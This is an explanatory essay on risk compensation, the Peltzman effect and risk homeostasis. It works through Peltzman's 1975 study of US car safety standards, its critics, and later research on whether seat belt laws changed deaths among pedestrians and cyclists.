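# Risk compensation in road safety, HIV prevention and vaccination, and its bearing on AI safety

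## What risk compensation is and how researchers measure it

Risk compensation is an increase in risky behaviour caused by a measure that makes the behaviour safer. A seat belt makes a driver less likely to die in a crash, but if the driver then feels safe enough to go a little faster, a crash becomes more likely, which offsets some of the belt's benefit. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention workers, James Hedlund described risk compensation as the hypothesis that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. Economists often call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that American car safety rules had led drivers to take more risks.

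The idea of risk compensation is older than seat belt laws. Gibson and Crooks wrote in 1938 that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin. Smeed, writing about British roads in 1949, agreed that drivers would nearly always tend to compensate, but saw no reason why this should always bring accidents back to exactly the same number. Researchers have since applied the argument to HIV prevention, vaccination and AI systems, and much of it still depends on Smeed's distinction between partial and complete compensation.

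### The arithmetic

The direct effect of a measure is how much it would reduce harm if nobody changed their behaviour. The offset share is the part of the direct effect that is lost because people do change their behaviour.

Suppose that 1,000 drivers die in crashes each year, and that a new device cuts deaths per crash by 40%. With no change in driving, 600 would die. But drivers become a little less careful and crashes rise by 10%, so 660 die, a fall of 34% instead of 40%. The offset share is the part of the direct effect that is lost, here 6 of 40 percentage points, or 15%. In general, if the device cuts deaths per crash by a fraction d and crashes rise by a fraction c, the offset share is c(1 − d)/d.

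| Rise in crashes | Change in drivers' deaths | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −40% | 0% |
| 10% | −34% | 15% |
| 30% | −22% | 45% |
| 67% | 0% | 100% |
| 100% | +20% | 150% |

Drivers would have to crash two-thirds more often to lose the whole benefit of this device. If a device cut deaths per crash by only 10%, an 11% rise in crashes would cancel the benefit. If it cut them by 90%, crashes would have to become ten times as common. A change in behaviour therefore means little unless it is compared with the direct effect. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) make this point about HIV in *Give PrEP a chance*. They argue that most research on compensation there has measured sexual behaviour rather than whether the protection against HIV became less effective, which is the evidence that matters.

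The device does not protect pedestrians and cyclists, who now face 10% more crashes. If 200 of them died each year before, and their deaths rise in proportion to crashes, 220 die now. Total deaths fall from 1,200 to 880, but they would have fallen to 800 if nobody had driven differently. The offset share is therefore 20% when researchers count everyone's deaths, compared with 15% when they count only occupants'. Researchers can also use deaths among non-occupants to test for compensation, because a seat belt can affect those deaths only by changing how people drive.

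Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, wrote the same relation with a feedback term, f, in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). The actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change that engineers would expect if users did not respond, so the offset share is −f. One of the experiments he reviews comes close to measuring the offset share directly. Drivers sat in a stationary car and judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one, while the experimenters switched the stationary car between high and low acceleration. High acceleration would have given drivers 0.50 seconds of extra margin if they had accepted the same gaps, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset about three-quarters of the gain. This share applies to a time margin on a private road, and nobody can convert it into an effect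 on deaths.

### Why people might compensate

Peltzman reasoned that drivers want safety but also want what he called driving intensity, which includes speed, thrills and occasional lapses of attention. More intensity brings a higher chance of death. A safety device reduces that added risk, so drivers tend to choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of a good when its price falls. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, stresses that this prediction is modest. A rational driver may give up part of the safety gain to drive faster and still end up safer than before, and the theory doesn't predict how large that part will be.

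Evans doubted that drivers make such trades. He found it hard to picture a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45, and he cited a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants were just driving around in the air conditioning, with no particular destination. These examples are evidence against a model in which drivers speed only to save time. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea, since drivers can also speed for pleasure.

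Psychologists explain risk compensation in terms of perceived risk. Drivers respond to how dangerous the road feels, so they tend to take less care when a measure makes it feel safer. Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix describes, distinguished objective safety from subjective safety and argued that danger grows when subjective safety rises more than objective safety. For example, if a road authority clears the view at a junction, drivers may overestimate how much safer it has become and approach so much faster that accidents increase. This explanation also implies that people will not compensate for protection they do not notice, such as a steel beam inside a car door.

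### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is that some compensation occurs, and few people dispute it for measures that users can see and feel. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman says his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response and argue about its size in particular cases. But even this claim can fail. Evans suggested that buckling a belt might remind a driver of crashing and encourage more careful driving, which would make the offset share negative.

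A stronger claim is that compensation is partial, with an offset share between 0% and 100%. In another study that Evans reviews, Swedish drivers with studded winter tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them but still kept a larger margin against skidding.

The claim that compensation is complete means that the offset share is 100% and the safety measure achieves nothing. Evidence that people drive faster with better tyres does not support this claim, although writers on both sides have sometimes argued as if it did.

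Finally, people may compensate so much that a safety measure increases harm. Evans's best example is the marked pedestrian crossing. Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but even after adjusting for that, pedestrians were hit about twice as often there. Evans took this as clear evidence that the markings gave pedestrians confidence that drivers' behavior did not justify. The figures are suggestive, but alone they do not rule out the possibility that the rate was higher because less able walkers prefer marked crossings.

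### Risk homeostasis

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, developed the best-known version of the claim that compensation is complete. *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) argues that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the target level of risk in the population. His *Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, compares the mechanism to a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their driving to close any gap. Their combined actions produce the year's accidents, and news and experience of those accidents later affect the risk that drivers perceive. On this theory, other changes affect the accident rate only temporarily, and a lasting change requires a change in the target level of risk.

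In Wilde's example, cigarettes become half as deadly, and smokers who care about their health as much as before smoke twice as many. For the device in the table, his theory implies that crashes would settle about 67% above their old level. He concluded that engineering and training cannot lower the accident rate for long, but that rewards for accident-free driving can, because they change how much risk people want.

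His evidence includes Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Serious accidents dropped sharply, then returned to their former level as people found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. In Finland, engineers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected road and compared it with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark, and accidents per kilometre did not fall. Both cases show people responding to perceived danger, but they don't establish that people always respond by exactly the amount needed to restore a fixed level of risk.

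Critics challenged the generality of risk homeostasis theory. Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, found all the accident data he examined incompatible with the theory, and concluded that road users can cancel a safety gain completely but do not commonly do so. Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, replied that Evans's seven cases did not justify rejecting the theory.

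Wilde and Evans disagree partly about how to measure risk. Wilde holds that accidents per hour on the road, or per head of population, stay constant. He can accept that deaths per kilometre have fallen, because people may use safer roads to travel further and faster. Evans replied that the differences are too large for this to explain. Deaths per unit of distance were more than nine times as high on some American rural roads as on urban motorways, and more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. For the two kinds of road to carry equal risk per hour, motorway traffic would have to move about nine times as fast as rural traffic, which it plainly does not.

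McKenna (1985), in *Do Safety Measures Really Work?*, listed the assumptions the theory needs: people have a simple mental picture of accident risk, detect every change in that risk, can compensate completely over time, and cannot be prevented from doing so. Wilde's feedback loop partly addresses the assumption about detection, since drivers might notice falling accident numbers without noticing the measure that caused them. But an individual sees very few serious crashes, and Evans thought that any effect of reading the national statistics must be minuscule.

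Vrolix also reports the complaint that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their target level of risk or how to measure it. Without a separate measurement of the target, a defender of his theory can explain any lasting fall in deaths by saying that the target fell too.

The theory has some experimental support. *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes and colleagues, reports a driving simulator study that found overcompensation on specific driving behaviours. They suggest that compensation may fall short elsewhere because drivers can't change their behaviour enough to cancel the safety gain. However, simulated crashes hurt nobody, so it is hard to infer how much drivers would compensate on a real road. Overall, there is strong evidence that compensation doesn't always offset 100% of a safety gain, but this evidence doesn't rule out partial compensation.

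### Effects that look similar

Self-selection is a difference between adopters and non-adopters that existed before adoption. It can hide compensation or imitate it. Cautious people are more likely to wear seat belts, so a simple comparison of wearers with non-wearers overstates the belt's benefit and may hide any extra risk-taking. Evans describes holders of an American sports-car racing licence who crashed more often on ordinary roads than matched drivers did. Their skill may have made them bold, or perhaps bold drivers sought the licence and would have crashed even more without the training.

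In insurance, moral hazard means that policyholders take less care because the insurer will pay and cannot watch how they behave. Vrolix distinguishes this from the tendency to file more claims once insured, which economists also call moral hazard but which causes no accidents. Risk compensation involves a similar incentive, but a seat belt makes injury less likely, while insurance shifts the cost of a crash to someone else.

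Crowding out happens when one party's safety effort replaces another's. If the state begins to inspect brakes and car owners stop having their mechanics check them, the total safety effort may hardly grow, even though nobody drives any faster. Rojas Castro and colleagues also distinguish risk compensation from disinhibition, in which a person stops caring about the risk, for example when drunk, rather than judging it to be lower.

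### How researchers try to measure it

Calculating an offset share requires estimates of both the direct effect and the actual effect, which usually come from different kinds of data. Crash tests measure what a belt does in a collision, as do comparisons of belted drivers with unbelted passengers in the same car in real crashes. But crash tests can't show whether drivers speed up when belted, and police crash reports omit drivers who avoided crashing. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that crash-based studies estimate that belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states estimate around 10%. They attribute the gap to ignored behaviour and self-selection, but also acknowledge that the studies estimate different quantities, so subtracting one figure from the other does not give the offset.

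The simplest way to look for the actual effect is a before-and-after comparison, but anything else that changed in the meantime can easily distort the result. After a Nigerian state made motorcycle helmets compulsory, recorded deaths per two-year period rose from 5 to 18, and the death rate per registered motorcycle rose by 171%. Evans doubted that the law had caused the increase, because officials may merely have become better at recording casualties, and the numbers are tiny.

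Researchers can deal with some of this by following many states over many years and comparing those that have passed a law with those that have not yet. This removes the effect of a recession or a change in petrol prices that hits all the states alike. Because the figures cover the whole population, they include drivers who never crashed. The comparison still depends on the states having had similar trends before the laws passed, and Maheshri and Winston note that researchers can seldom tell from state totals which drivers changed their behaviour.

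An instrumental variable changes how many people use a safety measure but affects the outcome only through that use. A seat belt law might serve as one if it does not coincide with other changes, such as more police patrols, because it makes people buckle up for reasons unrelated to their own caution. Klick and Stratmann (2003), in *Offsetting Behavior in the Workplace*, needed an instrument because inspectors concentrate on the worst offenders, so inspections and deaths would rise together even if inspections saved lives. Using one, they still found that more inspections led to more deaths. The credibility of such a result depends on the instrument, and Maheshri and Winston think good ones are very scarce in road safety, since a driver's temperament affects nearly everything a researcher might use.

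Regression discontinuity uses an arbitrary cutoff to estimate an effect. If a health service offers a vaccine only to children born on or after 1 January, those born in late December and early January should be alike in almost everything except the offer. A sudden jump in later behaviour at that birth date therefore suggests that the vaccine caused the change. The estimate is credible for people near the cutoff but less informative about others.

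Random assignment removes self-selection, but a blinded trial cannot detect compensation caused by knowing that one is protected. In a blinded trial, some participants receive the real product and others a placebo, and nobody is told which. This measures the product's direct effect well, but it gives both groups the same information about whether they are protected. If participants take more risks because they hope they have the real product, both groups do so equally, and the trial shows no difference in risk-taking between them. Rojas Castro and colleagues argue that a proper test would compare people who believe they are protected with people who believe they are not, and that such a trial would be unethical.

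An open-label trial, in which participants know what they are taking, comes closer. If researchers give the product to one randomly chosen group immediately and to another later, they can compare the behaviour of people who know they have it with that of people who know they are still waiting. Many open-label studies instead extend earlier blinded trials and give everyone the product. Without a waiting group, these studies are again before-and-after comparisons, among volunteers who have already had months of counselling about risk.

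## Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety standards

Peltzman's 1975 study, which gave the Peltzman effect its name, compared the whole United States before and after the first American car safety standards. Peltzman concluded that the standards had saved no lives. Six years later, another researcher estimated that they had saved 37,000 lives in four years.

### The standards and their expected benefit

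The federal government regulated ship safety before the Civil War and train and aircraft safety by the 1920s, but it left cars almost unregulated until 1966. According to *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (Rothberg, 1976), President Johnson asked Congress in March 1966 for the power to set safety standards for all motor vehicles. A House committee held seven days of hearings and was disturbed by evidence that manufacturers put styling, power and speed ahead of protection in a collision. The Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 to 0. The Act let the government specify how well a part had to perform, but left the design to the manufacturer.

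The new standards applied to cars built from 1968 onwards. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter on the work of Peltzman and his colleagues, lists the main requirements of the period: seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The braking system helps a driver avoid a crash, while the other items make a crash easier to survive.

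Peltzman began with engineering studies, which implied that road deaths would be about 20% higher without the safety devices. The devices should therefore have cut deaths by about 17%, and crashes would have to rise by about 20% to cancel that cut.

Later engineering estimates were mostly lower. A chapter of Leonard Evans's 1991 book, reproduced by Science Serving Society, collects estimates made during the 1980s by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was responsible for the standards. The largest single effect came from the steering column. The agency's analyst, Kahane, compared drivers' deaths with those of front-seat passengers, whom the column does not protect, and found a 13% reduction in drivers' risk in frontal crashes. A driver and passenger in the same car are in the same crash at the same speed, so this comparison comes close to measuring the direct effect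 alone. A second comparison, between drivers in frontal and in other crashes, gave 11%. Across all crashes and all occupants, the reduction was 4.4%.

| Change to the car | Estimated cut in car occupants' deaths |
|---|---|
| Energy-absorbing steering column with limited movement | 4.4% |
| Improved instrument panel | 1.7% |
| Beams in the side doors | 1.7% |
| Stronger door locks | 1.5% |
| Dual brake cylinders | 0.9% |
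| Stronger roof | 0.4% |
| Bonded windscreen | 0.4% |
| Head restraints | 0.3% |

Evans multiplied the remaining risks instead of adding the percentages, because better brakes and a softer steering column cannot both save the same driver. This gave a combined reduction of 10.9%. He then raised the figure by half, to 16%, to allow for improvements too small to detect in crash records, and reported that many automotive engineers put the total between 10% and 20%. His list of improvements leaves out seat belts. His figures imply that about 28,000 car occupants died in 1980, so a 10.9% reduction would save a little over 3,000 lives a year once every car on the road complied.

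### How Peltzman estimated the effect

To measure what the standards achieved, Peltzman needed to know how many people would have died without them, which nobody can observe. Deaths per mile fell after 1966, but they had been falling for most of the century.

He therefore fitted a statistical model to the American death rate from 1947 to 1965, before federal regulation. The model related deaths per mile to income, the cost of having an accident, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the proportion of young people and a time trend. Income and accident cost came from his theory of driving intensity, in which drivers have more reason to hurry when they can earn more and less reason when a crash would cost them more. The trend stood for everything that had been improving steadily, such as roads and medical care.

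Next he put the actual values of these variables for 1966 to 1972 into the fitted model to project what each year's death rate would have been without regulation, if the old relationships had continued. If D is the actual rate and D* the projected one, the estimated effect of regulation is (D − D*)/D*. If the effect had been close to the engineering estimates, actual death rates would have been well below the projected ones, but Peltzman found almost no difference between them.

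A total effect of zero could mean that the devices did not work. To check, Peltzman compared actual deaths with projected deaths separately for vehicle occupants and other road users. He reported that occupants' deaths were lower than projected and other road users' deaths were higher, as would be expected if the devices worked but drivers took more risks. Nonfatal accidents also exceeded the model's projection, which fits the same explanation.

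An invented example shows how extra crashes can cancel the benefit of safety devices. Without the devices, 100 people die, 75 of them occupants and 25 pedestrians and others. The devices prevent 17 of the occupant deaths, leaving 58 and 25. If drivers then crash 20% more often, the figures rise to about 70 and 30, and the total returns to about 100. Occupants are still slightly safer than before, but pedestrians are a good deal less safe. Of the 17 deaths added by the extra crashes, 12 are occupants.

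Peltzman said the result he could put forward "most confidently" was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". This does not quite amount to an offset share of 100%. He said the engineering studies might overstate what the law achieved, both because drivers might respond by taking more risks and because motorists would have bought some of the equipment anyway. Rothberg mentions that Congress set quality rules for seat belts in 1963 because it expected growing demand to bring shoddy ones onto the market. To the extent that buyers were already choosing safer cars, the law added less protection than the devices provide, so drivers had less to offset. In the monograph he published at the end of 1975, Peltzman claimed only that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

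Peltzman was asking whether the law had achieved its stated goal of fewer deaths and injuries. He was not weighing costs against benefits, and he did not claim that drivers gained nothing. The economist David Henderson, who attended the UCLA workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, recalls on Econlib pointing out at the time that people who can drive more intensely at the same risk benefit by saving time.

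### Why the projection is fragile

The study quickly attracted attention outside economics. A June 1975 *Business Week* article focused heavily on Peltzman's work, according to Reason's profile of him, *Spotlight* (1976). Road safety specialists soon attacked the study, and much of their criticism concerned the projection.

Fitting a model with six explanatory variables and a constant means estimating seven numbers from only nineteen annual death rates. Some of the variables also tend to rise together, as income and speed did, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each one matters. Such a model can fit the past very well and still project badly, because the projection depends on how much weight the fit happened to give each variable.

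Small errors in the projection also accumulate. Suppose that death rates would have fallen by 2% a year without the standards, but the model projects a fall of 3%. After seven years the projected rate is about 7% too low, and the study would miss a real benefit of 7%. The benefit Peltzman was looking for may not have been much larger than that, because the standards applied only to new cars, and old ones take many years to leave the road. If half the cars in use had the new equipment, Evans's 10.9% would come to about 5% of occupants' deaths. The separate projections for occupants and pedestrians also have their own errors. If the pedestrian projection is slightly too low, actual deaths will exceed it, which looks exactly like compensation.

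H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them unstable. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains his objections and Peltzman's reply. Joksch considered the equations useless for prediction, which was what Peltzman had used them for. He thought some of the variables were arbitrary, found that some were correlated with one another, and complained that important factors were missing. Peltzman had also compared different places at one time, and Joksch found that important factors had different effects in that comparison than in the national series. Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident record. Joksch also built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily an analyst can misuse a trend.

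These are reasons to distrust the estimate of zero, but they do not show that the true figure was large. Graham and Garber (1984) showed in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that reasonable changes to the model altered its results considerably. Their own analysis of death rates suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Engineers had expected the equipment to save a few thousand people a year, which would give a total of the same order of magnitude.

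The federal standards applied to the whole country at once, so there were no states without them to compare against. Better statistics could not have fixed this basic weakness of a before-and-after comparison.

### Robertson's counter-estimates

Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that Peltzman had lumped together deaths with different causes. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) revised the model to account for whether cars or motorcycles were involved and removed proxies he considered distorting. He concluded that the standards and earlier state requirements to fit seat belts had substantially reduced occupants' deaths, and that pedestrian deaths had not changed.

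His point about motorcycles is strong. If more people take up motorcycling, more motorcyclists die, however carefully everyone else drives. Evans notes that the most common kind of fatal motorcycle crash involves no other vehicle. A rise in motorcyclists' deaths is therefore weak evidence that car drivers have become reckless. Pedestrian deaths are a better test, but Peltzman and Robertson disagreed about them.

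Robertson's own later estimate had the opposite problem. In 1981 he compared cars of different ages instead of using the national time series, drawing on the federal register of fatal crashes for 1975 to 1978. Cars built to the standards had much lower death rates per mile than older ones. He concluded that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years: 26,500 occupants, 7,600 pedestrians, 2,000 motorcyclists and 1,000 cyclists.

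The problem is visible in the figures for people outside the car, whom padded panels and collapsing steering columns cannot protect. Evans calculated that 4,665 motorcyclists had died in crashes with the newer cars, so Robertson's figure implied that rules written mainly for car occupants had cut such deaths by 30%. Another researcher, Orr, reanalysed the data in 1984 and attributed most of the difference to the age of the cars. Younger drivers tend to drive older cars, and crash more. This self-selection was hard to avoid because the register began in 1975, when the newest cars from before the standards were already about eight years old. Orr put the true saving between zero and 9,200 lives.

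Robertson answered with a different model and a larger estimate of more than 15,000 lives saved in 1979 and again in 1980. Orr replied that the new model had the same flaw. Evans agreed with Orr, because belts were saving fewer than 1,000 people a year in 1980 and the steering columns would save about 1,300 once all cars had them. That left some 13,000 of the lives in Robertson's yearly estimate unexplained. Evans thought that Peltzman's estimate of zero lives saved and Robertson's of 37,000 both probably reflected "the triumph of zeal over science".

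Evans objected partly to Peltzman's method, because an analyst has a great deal of freedom in choosing the variables and whether to use the logarithm or the square of the death rate, and readers can rarely tell whether those choices were made to discover something or to support a prior belief. He also doubted that the standards had led drivers to take more risks, because most drivers could not see what had changed. Elsewhere in the book, as reproduced by Science Serving Society, he writes that he knows of no safety change invisible to road users that produced a measurable response.

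This objection is strong for the standards that Peltzman studied. A driver cannot feel how a steering column will behave in a collision, and a second brake circuit makes no difference until the first one fails. Drivers could feel a seat belt, but few wore one. The equipment that provided most of the protection was therefore the least likely to change how anyone drove. Buyers might still have gathered from advertising or the news that new cars were safer, but that impression seems unlikely to have caused a 20% rise in crashes.

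### Re-estimates and Peltzman's later view

Economists who re-examined the question in the 1980s mostly accepted Peltzman's theory but rejected his estimate. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used national time series. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering effects of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data. His results strongly indicated that the standards had reduced deaths, and he found little or no evidence of compensation.

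The offset share is about 100% by Peltzman's estimate, well below that by Crandall and Graham's, and close to zero by Garbacz's. The later results make a complete offset unlikely, especially as Garbacz started from Peltzman's model. They are much less useful for distinguishing a small offset from none, because they rely on the same kind of data that made the original estimate so unstable. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, used a broader theory that drew on psychology as well as economics, but still described their estimates as imprecise. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observe that most earlier tests had found some offsetting behaviour but had used aggregate data.

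Peltzman later took a similar view of his own evidence. In Peltzman and Strong's interview for *Chicago Booth Review*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to do it again. He still thinks it gave a provocative answer to a well-posed question. He reasons that a rule stops people from doing what they would otherwise do but leaves their incentive to do it in place, so any regulation should produce some offsetting behaviour, and the argument is about how much.

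Peltzman also says that he began the study expecting to measure the regulations' benefit. He asked his research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without them, and the assistant couldn't find a benefit. They arrived at the drivers' response only after investigating further. This was a legitimate way to proceed, but the contrast between occupants and pedestrians was an explanation for a puzzling result, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been.

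Better evidence on how much drivers compensate required a safety measure that they would notice and that started at different times in different places. State seat belt laws, which began to take effect in the mid-1980s, met both conditions.

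## Seat belt laws and belt wearing

In December 1984, New York became the first American state to require seat belt use, and by the end of 1995 every state except New Hampshire had a general belt law. Some of these laws had primary enforcement, which lets police stop and fine a driver simply for not wearing a belt. Others had secondary enforcement, which lets police do so only after stopping the car for another offence.

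### The non-occupant test

The non-occupant test is a check for extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, because a car's seat belts can affect them only by changing how people drive. Deaths inside the car are harder to interpret, because belts reduce them directly while any extra risk-taking increases them.

The expected increase in non-occupants' deaths depends on how many people start wearing belts. Suppose that a belt cuts the wearer's risk of dying by 45%, the figure used by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and that a law persuades 22 of every 100 drivers to start wearing one. To lose the whole benefit, those 22 would have to crash 82% more often. If they previously crashed as often as everyone else, total crashes would rise by about 18%, and so would non-occupants' deaths. If riskier driving cancelled only a quarter of the new wearers' protection, non-occupants'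 deaths would rise by 4% or 5%.

An increase that small is hard to detect. About 5,000 non-occupants died each year in the United States during the 1980s and 1990s, or roughly 100 per state. Chance can easily move a count of 100 by 10% from one year to the next. The number of people walking and cycling also changes, and researchers rarely have good figures for it. The test is therefore much better at detecting complete compensation than a small offset.

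### How belt wearing can imitate compensation

The best-known application of the test is Cohen and Einav's 2003 study, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. They followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Unlike most earlier researchers, they had data on how many people wore belts as well as when each law began. Most of the figures on belt wearing came from roadside surveys, in which observers at junctions counted belted people in the front seats.

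With these data they could show how a study might find compensation that was not there. The table gives their estimates of how deaths per mile differ when belt use is 10% higher, for example 55% instead of 50%.

| Comparison | Occupants' deaths | Non-occupants' deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Across states as well as over time | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Within each state over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Only the changes in belt use that laws brought about | −1.3% | −0.4%, not distinguishable from zero |

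In the first row, more occupants and more non-occupants died where more drivers wore belts. The non-occupant deaths alone would look like strong evidence for compensation, but the occupant deaths suggest a different explanation. People on dangerous roads have more reason to buckle up, so danger can cause belt wearing. When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself, higher belt use went with fewer deaths in both groups. They think this bias probably explains why two earlier researchers, Garbacz and Risa, had found more deaths where belt use was higher.

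Comparing a state with itself does not remove the problem completely. A state where deaths are rising might run a campaign to promote seat belts, and belt use would then rise along with deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore used the laws as instruments, counting only the part of the change in belt use that the laws explained. A law with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and one with primary enforcement by about 22. The size of the fine made no clear difference. Four states repealed their laws and later reinstated them. In the few figures available, belt use fell sharply after repeal and recovered immediately when the law returned.

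The method works only if states did not pass belt laws in response to changes in road deaths. Cohen and Einav argue that politics mostly decided the timing. Opponents raised concerns about individual rights and discriminatory policing, and supporters had to wait for a legislative session with room for traffic safety. Cohen and Einav also tested whether earlier trends in deaths predicted the passage of a law and found no significant relationship. A publicity campaign that accompanied a law could still have made people drive more carefully, which would hide some compensation.

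Their main estimate was that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives, depending on the model's form. The official estimate was 5,536. They found no significant effect on non-occupants, on pedestrians alone, or on the number of accidents in a smaller sample of 17 states.

The margin of error for non-occupants' deaths includes a rise of as much as 11% when belt use goes from 30% to 52%. By the arithmetic above, a rise that large would mean an offset share of about 60%. The study is therefore good evidence against complete compensation, but it does not rule out a substantial partial offset.

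One of Cohen and Einav's results suggested risk compensation. When they related deaths directly to the laws and used logarithms to measure proportional changes, non-occupants' deaths were almost 9% higher under primary enforcement. Taken at face value, that is an offset share of about half. They doubted this reading because the increase disappeared when they measured deaths per mile without logarithms, and because it remained when they held belt use constant, although compensation for wearing a belt should work through belt use. They did not explain the increase.

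### What longer data added

In *Mandatory seatbelt laws and traffic fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2024) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. The extra 22 years covered 21 states that upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer estimator, because the standard method can give misleading results when a law's effect grows over time or differs between states.

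The working paper *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022) found that primary laws cut occupants' deaths by 5% to 9%. Before a primary law took effect, occupants' deaths followed much the same path as in other states. They fell by about 5% in the year the law began and were almost 9% lower after four years or more. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, and the estimates depended on the method.

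For non-occupants, the main estimates were close to zero for every kind of law, but they were not very precise. For states that began with primary enforcement, the estimate was a fall of about 4%, with a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points either way. When Anderson and colleagues grouped all primary laws together, they estimated a fall of about 7% with a margin of about 7 points, a range that includes little or no increase.

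Some of the alternative estimates showed increases. Weighting by population gives large states more influence, and taking logarithms treats equal percentage changes equally.

| Law and method | Period | Change in non-occupants' deaths | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary law, logarithms | 1983–1997 | +10% | Borderline |
| Primary law, logarithms | 1983–2019 | +8% | No |
| Secondary law, logarithms, newer estimator | 1983–2019 | +5% | Borderline |
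| Upgrade to primary, weighted by population | 1983–1997 | +14% | Yes |
| Upgrade to primary, weighted by population | 1983–2019 | +3% | No |
| Upgrade to primary, weighted, newer estimator | 1983–2019 | +9% | Yes |

The 14% figure is based on very few cases. Only five states and the District of Columbia had upgraded by 1997, three of them in the last months of that year, and California has far more people than the others combined. A weighted estimate for those years therefore depends heavily on what happened to Californian pedestrians after 1993. With the later upgrades included, the standard method gives only 3%, although the newer one gives 9%.

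Upgrades also did surprisingly little for occupants. Cohen and Einav estimated that an upgrade raised belt use by about 13 percentage points, which should have cut occupant deaths by around 8%. Anderson and colleagues' main estimate is a cut of about 1%. Compensation could explain the gap, especially alongside a rise in non-occupant deaths. But upgrades after 2000 may have raised belt use by much less than 13 points, because most people already wore belts. Anderson and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found large reductions from upgrading.

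### Why earlier studies disagreed

Britain required front-seat occupants to wear belts from 31 January 1983, at first for a three-year trial. Harvey and Durbin, in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (1986), used monthly figures to estimate how casualties changed for each kind of road user. According to a passage from their report quoted in Commercial Motor's *Trial Goes Full Circle*, the number of car drivers killed or seriously injured fell by 23%. The changes in these casualties among rear passengers (up 3%), cyclists (up 5%) and pedestrians (down 0.5%) were not statistically significant.

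Later reviews nevertheless cite the British evidence as support for compensation. Cohen and Einav list Harvey and Durbin among the researchers who found a significant increase in non-occupants' deaths. Both accounts can be true if deaths rose but serious injuries, which are far more common, did not. A change in deaths alone is weaker evidence, because deaths are fewer and their number varies more. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* attributed the changes among other road users to normal fluctuation, and reported that front-seat deaths had fallen about as much as expected.

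Britain also introduced evidential breath tests in 1983, and drink-drive casualties fell sharply that year. Less drunk driving would mean fewer pedestrian deaths, so the change could have hidden some risk compensation. It could also have made belts appear to protect car occupants more than they did. The geographer John Adams, a long-standing critic of the seat belt law, rejects as nonsense a claim that belts have saved 60,000 lives since the law took effect. In *Seat belts*, an open letter to a road safety group, he also objects to judging the law by total deaths alone, because a measure could reduce that total while killing more pedestrians and cyclists. He wants the group to say whether it finds that acceptable.

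In the United States, Evans and Graham (1991), in *Risk reduction or risk compensation?*, compared states and found a significant rise in non-occupants' deaths. (This is William Evans, an economist, not the traffic researcher Leonard Evans.) They had data only for 1984 to 1987, when many laws were new, and no figures for belt use. Cohen and Einav's longer study found a similar increase under primary enforcement. They also cite a New Jersey study in which deaths per accident fell after the law but the number of accidents rose.

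Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988), in *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, instead used non-occupants as part of a comparison group. In the first eight states with belt laws, they compared monthly deaths among front-seat occupants with those among rear passengers and non-occupants, whom the laws did not cover. This helps to remove the effects of the weather or the economy. But if risk compensation had led to more pedestrian deaths, the comparison would have made the laws look better than they were.

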